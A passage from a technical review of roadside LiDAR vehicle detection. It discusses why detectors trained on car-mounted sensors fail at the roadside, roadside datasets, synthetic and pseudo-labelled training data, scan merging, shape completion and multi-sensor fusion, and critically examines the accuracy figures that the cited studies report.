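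The network detected nothing at the default confidence cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 produced a few boxes that pointed in the wrong directions. The paper gave one example scan and no precision or recall for the roadside data, so how often the network fails there is unknown. Even on its own data, the network missed nearly half the cars.

The boxes that appeared at a cut-off of 0.3 suggest that the network still responded weakly to some vehicles, so a lower cut-off might recover some of them. However, the wrong headings would cause errors in any later step that compares a vehicle's direction with its lane.

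### Viewing angle, mounting height and beam pattern

Viewing angle probably contributed to this failure. Zhang and Jin noted that car datasets contain mostly nearby vehicles travelling in the same direction as the sensor, so many of the training examples show vehicles from behind. At an intersection, vehicles approach, leave, cross and turn. The same car can appear as a flat line of points, an L shape or a long side, depending on its heading and position.

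Mounting height affects which surfaces return pulses. From a roadside sensor 5 m up, a beam that reaches the near edge of a car's roof at 20 m slopes down by about 10°. From a car-mounted sensor at 1.7 m, the slope is only 0.6°, so the beams barely graze the roof. A network trained on data from car-mounted sensors has therefore had few examples of roofs.

Sensor height can also cause a simpler failure. SECOND and PointPillars both discard points more than 3 m below the sensor. If the sensor is 5 m above a flat road, a car 1.5 m tall lies between 3.5 and 5 m below it, so the software deletes every point on the car before the network runs. Extending the range is not enough, because the car's centre is still 3.25 m below the centre of the PointPillars anchor. The network would have to output Δz = −3.25/1.5, or about −2.2, when almost every value in its training data was close to zero. Engineers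 can avoid this by shifting the coordinates so that the road is at the height the network expects.

The New Jersey sensor stood on a tripod 1.7 m high, about the height of a sensor on a car roof, so neither effect of a tall pole explains that result. The different beam pattern is a more likely cause. A 128-beam sensor spaces the rows of points on a car differently from a 64-beam one, and more points do not help a network that has learned another pattern. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that such mismatches often degrade detectors severely even when both sensors are on cars. But Zhang and Jin did not vary the beams, the viewing angle and the surroundings separately, so their test cannot show how much each contributed.

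### Datasets recorded from the roadside

The most direct remedy is to record and label scans from roadside sensors. Several groups published datasets from 2021 onwards:

| Dataset | Site | Sensor | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS300+ | One large intersection in China | 80 beams, 5.5 m high | 1,246 scans in the first release |
| A9, later renamed TUMTraf | Motorway near Munich | 64 beams, 7 m high | 456 scans in the first release |
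| DAIR-V2X-I | Roadside sites in China | LiDAR and cameras | About 10,000 scans |
| V2X-Seq | Six intersections in China | LiDAR and cameras, also on cars | 95 sequences of 10 to 20 s |

A dataset with many labels can still lack variety. IPS300+ has about 320 labels per scan, or some 400,000 in its first release, but they all come from one intersection with a single background.

Labels are also expensive, and sites differ as much as sensors do. The sensors in the first two rows of the table differ in beam count, height and vertical field of view, and one covers slow, crowded traffic while the other covers a motorway. Researchers therefore looked for ways to reuse labels from one site at another.

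### From a Chinese intersection to a German motorway

In *Real-Time And Robust 3D Object Detection with Roadside LiDARs*, Zimmer, Wu and colleagues (2022) used transfer learning, training a network on a large dataset and then on a small one from the place where it will work. Their detector, SE-ProPillars, extends PointPillars. It gives more weight to the more informative points in each pillar. It also predicts how well each box fits and uses that prediction to correct the box's confidence score. During training, the software deletes, thins or swaps parts of the labelled cars to prepare the network for partly hidden vehicles.

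They trained a version of this detector on scans from one of the LiDARs in IPS300+. KITTI labels only the area ahead of the car, so they cut each roadside scan into four areas, one for each direction of traffic. They then trained it for another 100 passes over part of the A9 data and tested it on the rest.

On IPS300+, the detector reached an AP of 83.8% for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 54.9% at 0.7. On A9, after the extra training, it reached only about 31% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.25. The study's introduction gives the 50% figure for a threshold of 0.5, but the detailed results list it under 0.25. The study's target was at least 90% for cars.

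A threshold of 0.25 is very lenient, because a box of the right size can be off lengthwise by 60% of the car's length and still pass.

Zimmer and colleagues did not report results for the same detector trained only on the A9 scans, so it is also unknown how much of the 31% came from training on the Chinese data first. The drop from IPS300+ cannot be attributed to the change of site alone, because the motorway data also differed in sensor, traffic and amount of training material.

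To get more training data, they also created 2,000 labelled scans in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a virtual 64-beam sensor. A related study, *Real-Time and Robust 3D Object Detection Within Road-Side LiDARs Using Domain Adaptation* (2022), used partly synthetic scans and reported narrowing the gap between simulated and real data. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) addresses detection with training data from a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real site.

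### Training on labels from a background filter

Shahbaz, Agarwal and Sikka (2025), in *DINOSTAR*, avoided human labels in training altogether. They used the older background methods as a "teacher" that labels scans automatically, and trained a neural "student" on the results. The teacher works in four steps:

1. Record how often each distance occurs for each point position over many scans, and treat the most common distances as background. Allowing several per position accommodates moving leaves.
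2. Delete new points that are close to any of these distances.
3. Group the remaining points with DBSCAN and draw the smallest box around each group.
4. Discard boxes of implausible size. Label a box as a vehicle if its base is longer than its height, and otherwise as a pedestrian.

Shahbaz and colleagues trained the student, SECOND, on full scans, including the background, using the teacher's boxes as the correct answers. They started with 8,690 scans from their own intersection, recorded with a 64-beam sensor mounted about 3 m high. They then added 39,917 scans from a university campus, which a separately tuned teacher had labelled. People labelled only the 966 test scans from the intersection.

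The extra data roughly doubled the AP for pedestrians at the intersection, from 15.3% to 30.2% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and raised it from 40.8% to 61.4% at 0.25. But on IPS300+, the same student model scored below 1% at the 0.5 threshold, and the campus data lowered its score at 0.25 from 6.3% to 3.7%. It scored zero on A9, although A9 covers a motorway, which is a poor place to test pedestrian detection.

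Shahbaz and colleagues also trained the student on vehicles, but reported scores only for pedestrians. They conclude that the method performs about as well as training on human labels, but they report no results for a detector trained that way. *DINOSTAR* is therefore a promising way to label vehicles, but there is no evidence of how well the resulting detector works on them.

The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes. If the filter deletes a car waiting at a red light, the training data mark that car as background. A student that processes single scans could still learn to detect stopped cars, since they have the same shape as moving ones, but only if the teacher labels enough moving cars correctly. The student then labels the scans, and a new student trains on those labels. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and repeating the process could also reinforce an error that the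 student makes consistently.

### Turning car scans into roadside scans

In May 2026, Xia, Zhao and colleagues, in *Generating Roadside LiDAR Datasets from Vehicle-Side Datasets via Novel View Synthesis*, presented a way to reuse the large stock of labelled car data. Their method, VRS, reconstructs a street from scans made by a passing car and computes what a LiDAR on a pole would have measured:

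1. Separate the labelled vehicles from the background, and remove unlabelled moving vehicles with a car-trained detector.
2. Discard vehicles with too few points, and fill in the missing sides of the others.
3. Train one small network, called a neural field, for the background and one for each vehicle.
4. Place a virtual LiDAR at the roadside and compute where each of its pulses would land.
5. Reuse the vehicles' known boxes as labels for the new scan.

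A neural field F takes a position x and a direction d along a laser ray:

F(x, d) → (s, p)

The output s is the signed distance to the nearest surface, which is zero on the surface, and p is the probability that the pulse produces no return. When a ray crosses the boxes of several vehicles, the software computes a distance for each vehicle and one for the background. It ignores distances with p above 0.5 and keeps the shortest of the rest, so a near vehicle hides a far one. If none remain, the ray produces no point.

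A pole-mounted sensor also covers areas that the car never scanned, where a neural field can produce surfaces that do not exist. VRS therefore marks the space the car measured, adds a small margin and excludes background points beyond that margin.

Xia and colleagues tested this at one of the six intersections in V2X-Seq, which has simultaneous scans from cars and roadside sensors. They generated 11,196 synthetic scans from six virtual positions and trained PointPillars on four combinations of data. They then tested it on real roadside scans from the same intersection. The last column gives the AP for the boxes' footprints, ignoring height.

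| Training data | AP, 3D IoU 0.7 | AP, 3D IoU 0.5 | AP, footprint IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans from cars | 8.9% | 44.1% | 45.6% |
| Synthetic roadside scans | 42.2% | 81.7% | 79.2% |
| Real roadside scans | 66.1% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Real and synthetic roadside scans | 72.1% | 95.5% | 93.0% |

The first row helps explain why car-trained detectors fail. At the 0.7 threshold, the score is five times higher for footprints than for full 3D boxes, so many boxes were in roughly the right place on the road but had the wrong height or vertical position. A box 1.5 m tall with a perfect footprint fails the 3D test at 0.7 if it is shifted vertically by 0.27 m, while the 0.5 threshold allows a shift of up to 0.5 m. Such vertical errors hardly matter for a traffic count.

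But vertical errors are only part of the problem, since the car-trained detector's footprint score was also less than half that of the detector trained on real roadside scans. The car-trained detector still did much better than the New Jersey test would suggest. One reason may be that AP includes low-confidence detections that a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would discard. Another may be that the cars in V2X-Seq had driven through the test intersection.

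Synthetic scans helped most when real ones were scarce. With only 10% of the real roadside training data, adding synthetic scans raised PointPillars' AP at 0.7 from 12.1% to 49.3%. They also raised PV-RCNN's AP from 46.3% to 53.3% when it was trained on half the real data. VRS handles only cars so far, not pedestrians or cyclists. It also does not reproduce how the share of lost pulses changes with the viewpoint.

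### The same intersection and a new one

Test scores can be misleadingly high when the training data come from the same site, especially if neighbouring scans are split between the training and test sets. A parked car looks almost identical in consecutive scans, and a moving one has barely changed position, so a network can score well partly because it was trained on nearly the same scene.

Xia and colleagues split their scans 4:1 but do not state whether they kept whole sequences together. The cars and the roadside sensor also recorded the same traffic, so unless the split put scans of the same moment in the same set, the synthetic training scans could contain the same vehicles as the real test scans. Zhang and colleagues give the DAIR-V2X-I split only as percentages of the scans, which does not show whether the validation scans come from new intersections.

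Other tests give only partial evidence of how detectors perform in a new setting. The VPMambaNet paper presents results on KITTI as evidence of generalization, but the network was retrained on KITTI first. The paper also shows correct detections on A9 and on its own roadside data, but only in selected scans and without scores. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (2026) reports that cars and trucks were generally detected well at an intersection in New York, and describes its work as a single-site pilot.

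Xia and colleagues also provide the clearest test of a new site. They ran the detectors trained at one intersection, without further training, on 1,000 scans drawn at random from the other five intersections in V2X-Seq. With only real roadside training data, the AP at 0.7 fell from 66.1% to 38.1%, and the AP at 0.5 fell from 92.0% to 62.2%.

This time, vertical errors explain little of the drop, because the score for footprints, which ignore height, also fell from 97.5% to 66.8% at the lenient 0.5 threshold. The detector must have missed more cars, drawn more false boxes or placed more boxes inaccurately on the road, and any of these could affect a count or a warning.

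Adding the synthetic scans raised the AP at the new intersections to 46.7% at the 0.7 threshold and 69.3% at 0.5, recovering about a third of the loss at 0.7 and a quarter at 0.5. The synthetic scans came from the original intersection, so the gain probably reflects their six extra viewpoints rather than information about the new sites. Real training scans from several intersections might recover more, but the experiment did not include them. An agency installing such a detector at a new intersection would therefore need labelled scans from that intersection to measure how well it works.

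## Reconstructing whole vehicles from partial scans

When only some sides of a car return laser pulses, a detector has to estimate where the other sides are. Researchers have tried to fill in the rest of the vehicle, and they use the word "reconstruction" for three different techniques:

| Technique | Where the unseen surfaces come from | Use in the studies below |
|---|---|---|
| Model placement | A ready-made icon or 3D model | Live traffic display |
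| Scan merging | Other scans of the same vehicle | Vehicle type, size and speed |
| Shape completion | A neural network trained on other vehicles | More accurate position and size |

*RS2V-L* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "reconstruct" in another sense, for computing from roadside scans what a car's own LiDAR would have measured.

### A ready-made vehicle at each box

Model placement takes the position of each detected box and draws a standard vehicle there. Bai, Nayak and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Mobility Mirror*, describe a prototype that they had running by 2022 at an intersection in Riverside, California. They mounted a 64-beam LiDAR on a signal pole, about 4.4 m above the ground. The system works as follows:

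1. A computer at the intersection crops each scan to a square 102.4 m wide, centred on the sensor.
2. It fits a plane to the points, rotates the scan until the plane is level, and shifts the scan vertically to match the height of a car-mounted sensor.
3. A detector based on pillars draws the boxes and keeps those with a confidence score of at least 0.3.
4. A tracker gives each vehicle an identity number, and the software converts its position to latitude and longitude.
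5. The computer sends the results over the mobile phone network to a cloud server, which passes them to a tablet in a test car.
6. The tablet draws a blue icon for each detected vehicle on a satellite image of the intersection. An orange icon marks the test car, using its own GPS position.

The second step deals with the height problem that affects car-trained detectors. Bai and colleagues trained their network on nuScenes, and it worked at the roadside after a vertical shift of nearly 3 m. Versions trained on KITTI or the Waymo Open Dataset, also collected from cars, made almost no correct detections even with the same shift. Bai and colleagues attribute this to differences between the sensors. The nuScenes LiDAR has wider gaps between its beams than the one in Riverside, so the network had learned to work with sparser scans than the Riverside sensor produced.

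### What the live picture leaves out

To test the detector, Bai and colleagues picked 130 scans at random and used drone video to label 1,661 vehicles in the main part of the intersection. The video provided a record independent of the LiDAR; the Gwangju wrong-way test had no such record. The detector had 96.99% precision and 83.62% recall.

These percentages correspond to 1,389 vehicles found, 272 missed and 43 false boxes. An average scan contained about 13 vehicles, of which the detector found 11, and one scan in three had a false box. A driver could therefore trust almost every icon on the tablet, but could not assume that a stretch of road without icons was empty. Missed vehicles matter more than false ones to a driver about to turn across traffic.

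Bai and colleagues also drove a test car with centimetre-level satellite positioning through a wider area. The system tracked the car with the right identity 73.55% of the time when they allowed a position error of 2 to 3 m, but only about half the time when they required an error below 1 m. Tracking was much worse far from the pole, and they concluded that the intersection needed a second LiDAR at the opposite corner.

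The root-mean-square error (RMSE), an average that gives large errors extra weight, was 0.76 m for the car's position. Most of the error was along the direction of travel (0.69 m, compared with 0.33 m sideways). Bai and colleagues attribute the lengthwise error to imperfect synchronisation between the LiDAR and the GPS receiver, so some of it may come from the test rather than the detector.

The display also lags slightly behind the traffic. A scan took 285 to 335 milliseconds to reach the screen, including 100 to 150 for wireless communication, and the display updated three or four times a second. Just before an update, an icon can therefore show where a vehicle was about 0.6 seconds earlier, and a car at 50 km/h moves about 8 m in that time. This delay is acceptable for an overview of traffic but too long for emergency braking.

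Model placement adds no information about the vehicle itself. The icon looks the same whether the box rests on 20 returns or 500.

### Aligning scans of a moving vehicle

As a truck passes a fixed LiDAR, the sensor measures its front, then its side and finally its rear. Scan merging combines these views into one denser point cloud. The difficulty is that the truck moves between scans, so the software has to work out the movement before it can overlay the points. This step, called registration, looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise the distance between two scans:

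E(R, t) = (1/N) · Σ ‖R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

Here pᵢ is a point in one scan, qᵢ is the matching point in the other, and N is the number of pairs. The standard algorithm, iterative closest point (ICP), pairs each point with its nearest neighbour, solves for R and t, moves the scan, and repeats until the error stops falling.

Two scans rarely hit exactly the same spots on a truck, so paired points do not match perfectly even when the alignment is right. A variant called point-to-plane measures only the distance at right angles to the surface:

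dᵢ = (R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ)·nᵢ

The vector nᵢ is perpendicular to the surface at qᵢ, so points on the same flat panel have a distance of zero wherever on the panel they lie. The software can therefore learn little from a plain trailer side about how far the truck has moved forward. It needs wheels, edges or gaps to determine that.

### Counting truck axles

Highway agencies classify trucks largely by their axles, usually with sensors in the road surface or rubber tubes laid across it. In *Investigation of Truck Data Collection Using LiDAR Sensing Technology along Rural Highways* (2021), Ritchie, Tok and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tried to do this with a 32-beam LiDAR. They mounted it 2.05 m high beside a single-lane ramp to a truck weighing station on Interstate 5, about 6 m from the middle of the lane.

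After background subtraction, clustering and tracking, their software merges the scans of each vehicle:

1. Discard any scan with fewer than 20% of the points in the vehicle's fullest scan.
2. Remove stray points and align each scan roughly with the next, using point-to-point distances between heavily thinned clouds.
3. Refine the alignment with point-to-plane distances and much denser clouds. Allow rotation only about the vertical axis, because a truck stays on the road.
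4. Adjust all the alignments together so that small errors do not build up from scan to scan.

The software aligns each pair of scans with FilterReg, a relative of ICP that copes better with noise. It then traces the lowest points of the merged truck as seen from the side. Wheels reach down to the road, so each axle appears as a dip in this line. The software reduces the line to 200 heights and feeds them to ten neural networks, whose averaged scores determine the truck's class.

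The new alignment method appears to have merged 2.4% of vehicles badly, compared with 16.8% for an earlier method. The study defines these figures as the share merged well, but it presents the drop as a major improvement, so the definition is presumably reversed.

On about 3,100 test vehicles, the system correctly classified 99% of the 1,746 five-axle trucks with one trailer and 97% of the 934 vehicles in the two-axle, six-tyre truck class. It recognised only a third of the 12 trucks in Class 10, which have one trailer and at least six axles. The study's headline figure of 79% gives every class equal weight. Counting every vehicle equally gives about 97%, which is a better guide to performance at this site, but the system would make more errors on a highway with more of the rare types.

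It is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from merging. Ritchie and colleagues compared their 79% with 76% from an earlier study that used single scans, but that study had different vehicles and broader classes. Running the same classifier on single and merged scans would have shown how much merging helped.

To simulate another vehicle blocking the view, they also deleted consecutive scans of a truck as it approached, passed and left the sensor. The merged shape remained usable with up to five scans (half a second) missing while the truck approached or passed. When it was leaving, four missing scans spoiled the result. With seven missing, the alignment failed in every position. The ramp had only one lane, so real occlusions were rare and the method was not tested in dense traffic.

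*LiDAR Vehicle Point Cloud Reconstruction Framework for Axle-Based Classification* (Li, Tok and colleagues, 2023) is a journal article on the same approach. *Bridging the Modality Gap in Roadside LiDAR* (2026) merged scans into depth images so that a general-purpose vision-language model could classify trucks without being trained for the task.

### Size and speed from merged scans

A truck can have the right number of axles in a merged cloud and still be the wrong length. Zhang, in *3D urban traffic monitoring via roadside multi-beam lidar*, a 2023 doctoral thesis at Newcastle University, measured the errors in size. It compared four ways of merging scans from a 32-beam LiDAR 1.8 m above a street in Newcastle:

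| Method | How it aligns the scans | Length RMSE | Width RMSE | Height RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential ICP | One pair after another | 0.24 m | 0.17 m | 0.08 m |
| Sequential NDT | One pair after another, using local distributions of points | 0.15 m | 0.16 m | 0.13 m |
| GlobalICP | All scans together | 0.12 m | 0.13 m | 0.03 m |
| Image matching | Pairs of overhead images | 0.15 m | 0.17 m | 0.15 m |

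GlobalICP did best, probably because aligning all the scans together keeps errors from accumulating. Twenty people voted on the make and model of each vehicle from video, and the reference sizes came from the manufacturers' specifications. The sample was only 20 vehicles at one site, and the software used only scans taken within 6 m of the sensor. The thesis gives no size errors for single scans, so the table shows how accurate merged shapes were at close range but not how much merging improved accuracy.

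The evidence on speed is better, because the thesis compares results with and without alignment. A simple tracker follows the average position of a vehicle's returns. This point is ahead of the car's true centre as the car approaches, because most returns come from the front, and behind it as the car leaves, because most come from the rear. The tracked point therefore travels a shorter distance than the car. For a car 4.5 m long, the shortfall could approach 4.5 m over the whole pass. If the car travelled 30 m, the estimated speed would then be about 15% too low.

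Zhang reduced this error by matching overhead images of the vehicle from successive scans. The software slides one image over the other in 3 cm steps, finds the best match, and divides the shift by the time between scans to get the speed. In six passes by a test car with its own precise speed measurement, the RMSE fell from 0.4 to 0.2 m/s. The fastest pass averaged only 7.3 m/s (26 km/h). At higher speeds, successive scans would overlap less, which could make matching harder.

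Merging also requires the tracker to link the right scans. Most systems detect vehicles first and track only what they detect, so they lose distant clusters with few points. Zhang instead tracked every moving cluster first, then classified each whole track based on its largest clusters. For nine vehicles, the tracks then covered 91% of the scans in which the vehicle was visible, up from 70%. This recovered weak returns that a detector would have ignored on their own, but a track still has a gap wherever the vehicle produces no returns.

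Zhang had hoped to use merged shapes to tell cars, vans, trucks and buses apart, but the recordings contained too few complete trucks and buses to train a classifier.

### Predicting the missing surface

Shape completion can work from a single scan. The network learns what whole vehicles look like and predicts the parts that returned no pulses. *CFFCNet* (2025), a study from the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan, used shape completion to correct the position and size of detected vehicles.

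Its training data are 5,677 computer models of vehicles, each with eight simulated partial views. A partial view contains 500 to 2,000 points, and the complete version has 16,384. After a separate detector has found a vehicle, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Cut out the points in the vehicle's box and scale them to the size range of the training models.
2. Treat the side with the most points as an edge of the vehicle, and line it up with the same edge of an average-sized vehicle. This gives a first guess at the centre.
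3. Extract features from the points. A side branch of the network learns to predict the true centre, length, width and height.
4. Generate a coarse cloud of the whole vehicle from the original points and the overall features.
5. Add points in stages, using local features to place them.
6. Read the corrected position and size from the finished cloud.

Completion networks usually learn by minimising the Chamfer distance between the predicted cloud P and the true cloud Q:

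CD(P, Q) = Σ min‖p − q‖² + Σ min‖q − p‖²

The first sum adds the squared distance from each predicted point p to the nearest true point, and the second does the reverse. *CFFCNet* adds a penalty for errors in the centre and dimensions:

L = L_CD + 50·L_box

L_CD combines Chamfer distances at several stages, including one between the completed point cloud and the original partial scan, which penalizes shapes that don't fit the measured points. The factor of 50 brings the two parts of the loss to a similar scale.

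The extra penalty matters because researchers normally train such networks on data in which every vehicle is centred at the origin. In a real scan the centre is unknown and the detector's estimate of it is slightly wrong, so a network can produce a convincing car in the wrong place.

### Better boxes or better-looking cars

*CFFCNet* tested whether completion improves on the detector's original boxes. Four existing completion networks did not clearly improve the boxes on KITTI, even after training on the same shifted examples. Two of them, GRNet and SnowflakeNet, made the boxes less accurate in both position and size. Their output still looked like complete cars, so a realistic shape does not show that the box is accurate.

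On 2,258 vehicles from KITTI, *CFFCNet* reduced the average error in box length by more than 20%, to 8.5 cm, and nearly halved the error in height. The average position error was 9.3 cm after it filled in the partial scans.

However, the length result is less impressive because the test included only vehicles between 3.8 and 4.15 m long, to match the scale of the training data. Guessing 3.975 m every time would never be wrong by more than 17.5 cm. If the lengths were evenly spread, the average error would be about 8.8 cm, almost the same as the network's. The test also left out false detections and boxes whose heading was wrong by 10° or more. The position result is harder to attribute to the narrow range of lengths, since a fixed guess about size does not locate the centre.

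The roadside test used an 80-beam LiDAR at the corner of a campus intersection, and the network had no extra training on roadside data. Vehicles stopped every 2 m while the researchers measured their front and rear positions with precise satellite equipment. Completion reduced the average position error by 37.5%, to 5.1 cm, and the length error by more than 60%, also to 5.1 cm. Width and height remained less reliable because the proportions of the computer models differed from those of real vehicles.

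Completion has improved measured position and length at the roadside, as well as appearance, but in just 20 scans from ten stops. The position error in those scans was only about 8 cm before completion, compared with 0.76 m in Riverside. It is doubtful that completion would help with errors as large as Riverside's, because *CFFCNet* has trouble correcting a first position estimate that is badly wrong. It also runs after detection, so it could not have restored any of the 272 vehicles that the Riverside detector missed. Some other networks complete shapes inside the detector to strengthen weak evidence before it draws the boxes.

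### Telling measurements from guesses

The main objection to completed shapes is that their predicted parts look as certain as their measured ones. *CFFCNet* learns to turn at most 2,000 points into 16,384, so at least seven in eight points in a completed car are predictions. Suppose the scan captures only the front of a long pickup truck, and a network trained mostly on ordinary cars places the rear bumper 1 m too far forward. The rear would look as solid as the front, but the gap to the vehicle behind would appear 1 m too long, and that error would carry over into any count of near misses.

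An ordinary bounding box has the same weakness, but it is obviously an approximation. A dense point cloud is easier to mistake for a measurement, and someone who receives only the finished cloud cannot tell which points came from the sensor.

In *CFFCNet*, completion reduced the average position error for vehicles within 10 m from 14.6 to 9.6 cm but increased the width error from 4.8 to 5.7 cm. At that range the beams hit mainly the roof, which is narrower than the body, and the network made the whole car too narrow. A LiDAR on a tall pole also gets many of its returns from roofs, so the same error could well occur there.

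Merging scans partly addresses the objection because it fills gaps in one scan with points measured in another. It works best when the vehicle turns or passes close by. On a straight road, a single roadside LiDAR never measures the vehicle's far side. If a vehicle stays behind a bus for the whole pass, there are no useful scans to merge. Merging also takes time, so a collision warning for an approaching car would have to be issued without data on the car's rear.

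Mirroring the visible side of a vehicle can fill in the far side, because the left and right of most vehicles are nearly mirror images. *LiDARsim* (2020) built vehicles for a simulator by collecting the points on each vehicle over 25-second recordings and mirroring them across its lengthwise axis, much as VRS completes vehicles to make training data. *LiDARsim* took each vehicle's position from boxes drawn by people, whereas a live system has only the detector's estimate. If the estimated centre line is off by 10 cm, the mirrored side is off by 20 cm. Mirroring left to right also cannot show where an unseen rear bumper is.

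*CFFCNet* found a related problem in SnowflakeNet, which seemed to have learned to reflect the partial point cloud through the assumed centre of the vehicle. Because that centre was wrong, the completed vehicles were too long.

Uncertainty estimates would address the objection more directly. A network could give a range for each dimension, such as a length between 4.2 and 5.6 m, or produce several possible shapes from the same returns. The evidence would be strong where the shapes agreed, and later software could allow for the worst case where they differed. The ranges would also need testing. About 90% of true lengths, including those of vans and pickups, should fall inside a system's 90% ranges. *CFFCNet* produces a single shape without a range. The paper suggests generative models as a next step and describes managing their uncertainty as a key challenge.

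## Combining several LiDARs, cameras and vehicles

A second sensor across the road can measure the side of a car that is hidden from the first, which a network would otherwise have to estimate. It may also detect a car that the first sensor misses entirely. Cameras add colour and fine detail, and passing vehicles with their own LiDARs add further viewpoints. But the data from all these sources must be aligned in position and time, and any misalignment creates errors that don't occur with a single sensor.

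### Sharing points, features or boxes

Engineers call the combination of several sources fusion, and they can combine the data at three stages. Early fusion combines the raw points:

1. Each sensor sends its whole point cloud.
2. The software converts every point p from the second sensor into the coordinates of the first: p′ = R·p + t. Here R and t are the rotation and shift between the two sensors.
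3. One detector processes the merged cloud.

Intermediate fusion combines network features:

1. A computer at each sensor runs the first layers of a network, which produce a feature map of the scene from above.
2. It sends the map to the receiver, usually in compressed form.
3. The receiver lines the map up with its own and combines the two cell by cell. A network called F-Cooper keeps the larger value of each feature. V2X-ViT, a transformer, learns how much weight to give each source.
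4. The remaining layers draw the boxes.

Late fusion combines finished detections:

1. Each sensor runs a complete detector and sends its boxes and confidence scores.
2. The receiver converts the boxes into its own coordinates.
3. A matching algorithm pairs boxes that probably show the same vehicle, usually by the distance between their centres.
4. The software merges each pair and normally keeps the unpaired boxes as well.

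| Fusion | Data sent | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Early | All points | Surfaces that no sensor hit |
| Intermediate | Feature maps | The same, plus detail that the first layers discarded |
| Late | Boxes and scores | The same, plus vehicles that every detector missed on its own |

Suppose two LiDARs each get 13 returns from a car, too few for either detector to draw a box. Late fusion then has no boxes to combine. Early fusion gives one detector all 26 points, possibly from two sides of the car, which may be enough.

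The drawback of early fusion is the amount of data it sends. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *DAIR-V2X*, measured about 1.38 MB per scan for raw points and 336 bytes for boxes. At ten scans a second, that is about 110 megabits per second for raw points and 27 kilobits per second for boxes.

Feature maps can also be large. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) uses a detection grid of 100 by 252 cells. With 64 features per cell and four bytes per feature, a map of that size would take 6.5 MB, more than the raw points. Systems therefore compress the map or send only the most useful cells. The sender and receiver also need compatible networks to share feature maps, whereas a list of boxes can come from any detector.

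### Two LiDARs and two cameras on a gantry

*InfraDet3D* (Zimmer, Birkner and colleagues, 2023) used early and late fusion at an intersection in Munich, where two 64-beam LiDARs and two cameras hang from a gantry 20 m long. To merge the point clouds, the software thins them, describes the shape around each remaining point with 33 numbers, and matches similar points to get a rough alignment. It then refines the alignment with ICP. The whole process takes 18 milliseconds.

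After alignment, the root-mean-square distance between paired points was 0.45 m. The software had thinned the point clouds to a 2 m grid, so paired points could be some distance apart even with perfect alignment. The 0.45 m figure therefore does not directly measure how far out of place a car would appear.

PointPillars reached an mAP of 62.1% on merged point clouds from the two LiDARs (early fusion), compared with 46.1% when the software combined separate detections from each LiDAR (late fusion). Recall was 51% in both cases, but precision was 63% with early fusion and 47% with late fusion. Merging the point clouds therefore reduced false detections without increasing the share of road users detected. One likely reason is that late fusion keeps boxes detected by only one LiDAR, including false ones.

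These scores use an IoU threshold of only 0.1. A correctly sized box for a 4.5 m car can be 3.7 m off lengthwise and still pass, so the scores are a weak measure of position accuracy.

The cameras use a separate method. A network outlines each vehicle in the image, and the software projects the outline's lower edge onto the road and fits a rectangle to it. The software takes likely vehicle headings from the lanes on a detailed map. Late fusion then pairs camera and LiDAR boxes up to 3 m apart and keeps the LiDAR box from each pair.

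In the first camera's view, the full combination scored 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for one LiDAR and 49.0% for the camera alone. Some of the gain over one LiDAR may come from the second LiDAR. The second camera had poorer light and 2.5 times as many occlusions. In its view, the combination scored 33.2%, slightly below the 35.8% that the better-placed LiDAR scored alone.

Over the full test set, two LiDARs combined with two cameras scored 38.9%, compared with 62.1% for the merged LiDARs alone. The camera version discards detections outside the cameras' view, so the two scores may not cover the same road users. Still, Zimmer and colleagues report no result in which adding cameras improved on the merged LiDARs over the whole intersection.

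### A roadside LiDAR and a passing car

DAIR-V2X extends fusion to sensors on vehicles. Yu and colleagues drove a car with a 40-beam LiDAR through 28 intersections in Beijing, each with a 300-beam roadside LiDAR that covers a 100° sector. Their cooperative test uses about 9,300 pairs of nearly simultaneous scans and requires finding every vehicle in an area extending 100 m ahead of the car. The table gives the AP of PointPillars at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

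| Data | Overall | 30–50 m | 50–100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car only | 31.3% | 25.6% | 12.6% |
| Roadside only | 17.6% | 11.0% | 9.2% |
| Both, late fusion | 41.9% | 32.7% | 18.8% |
| Both, early fusion | 50.0% | 60.4% | 33.1% |

Early and late fusion both scored higher than either sensor alone. Early fusion's advantage over late fusion was largest between 30 and 50 m, where it scored nearly twice as high. This fits the example of the two weak views, although the study did not count how many vehicles both detectors had missed.

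The roadside LiDAR did worse than the car on its own, probably in part because the test area moves with the car and extends beyond the roadside sensor's field of view. The result does not mean that roadside LiDAR is less accurate within that field of view.

People labelled the car's scans and the roadside scans separately, and the combined labels serve as the ground truth. A vehicle hidden from both sensors has no label, so it never counts as a miss. The scores therefore measure how much sharing data improves detection, but not how many vehicles remain hidden from both sensors.

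### Three LiDAR resolutions at one intersection

An agency with a fixed budget may have to choose between LiDARs with more beams, additional LiDARs, or cameras. *RESOLVE* (Ding, Song and colleagues, June 2026) presents a dataset that allows a fairly direct comparison. The team mounted one 16-beam, one 64-beam and one 128-beam LiDAR at each of two diagonally opposite corners of an intersection in Arizona. Four traffic cameras cover the approaches. The dataset has about 26,000 LiDAR scans, 100,000 images and 220,000 labelled boxes in ten classes, recorded in sun, cloud, rain and darkness.

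Annotators drew the boxes on the merged point clouds of the two 128-beam sensors, and all three resolutions use the same boxes. Ding and colleagues included boxes with fewer than five points when scoring, so a missed car counts as an error even if the 16-beam sensors recorded very few points on it. Cui and colleagues' single-sensor test left out targets with fewer than 40 points.

Ding and colleagues trained ten detectors separately at each resolution. The mAP covers all ten classes and uses the centre-distance rule from *nuScenes*. The table gives results for six of the ten detectors and the mean across all ten.

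| Detector | Sensors | 16 beams | 64 beams | 128 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 75.1% | 79.7% | 80.6% |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 79.9% | 86.4% | 87.4% |
| TransFusion-L | LiDAR | 82.5% | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| LION | LiDAR | 88.1% | 95.1% | 95.9% |
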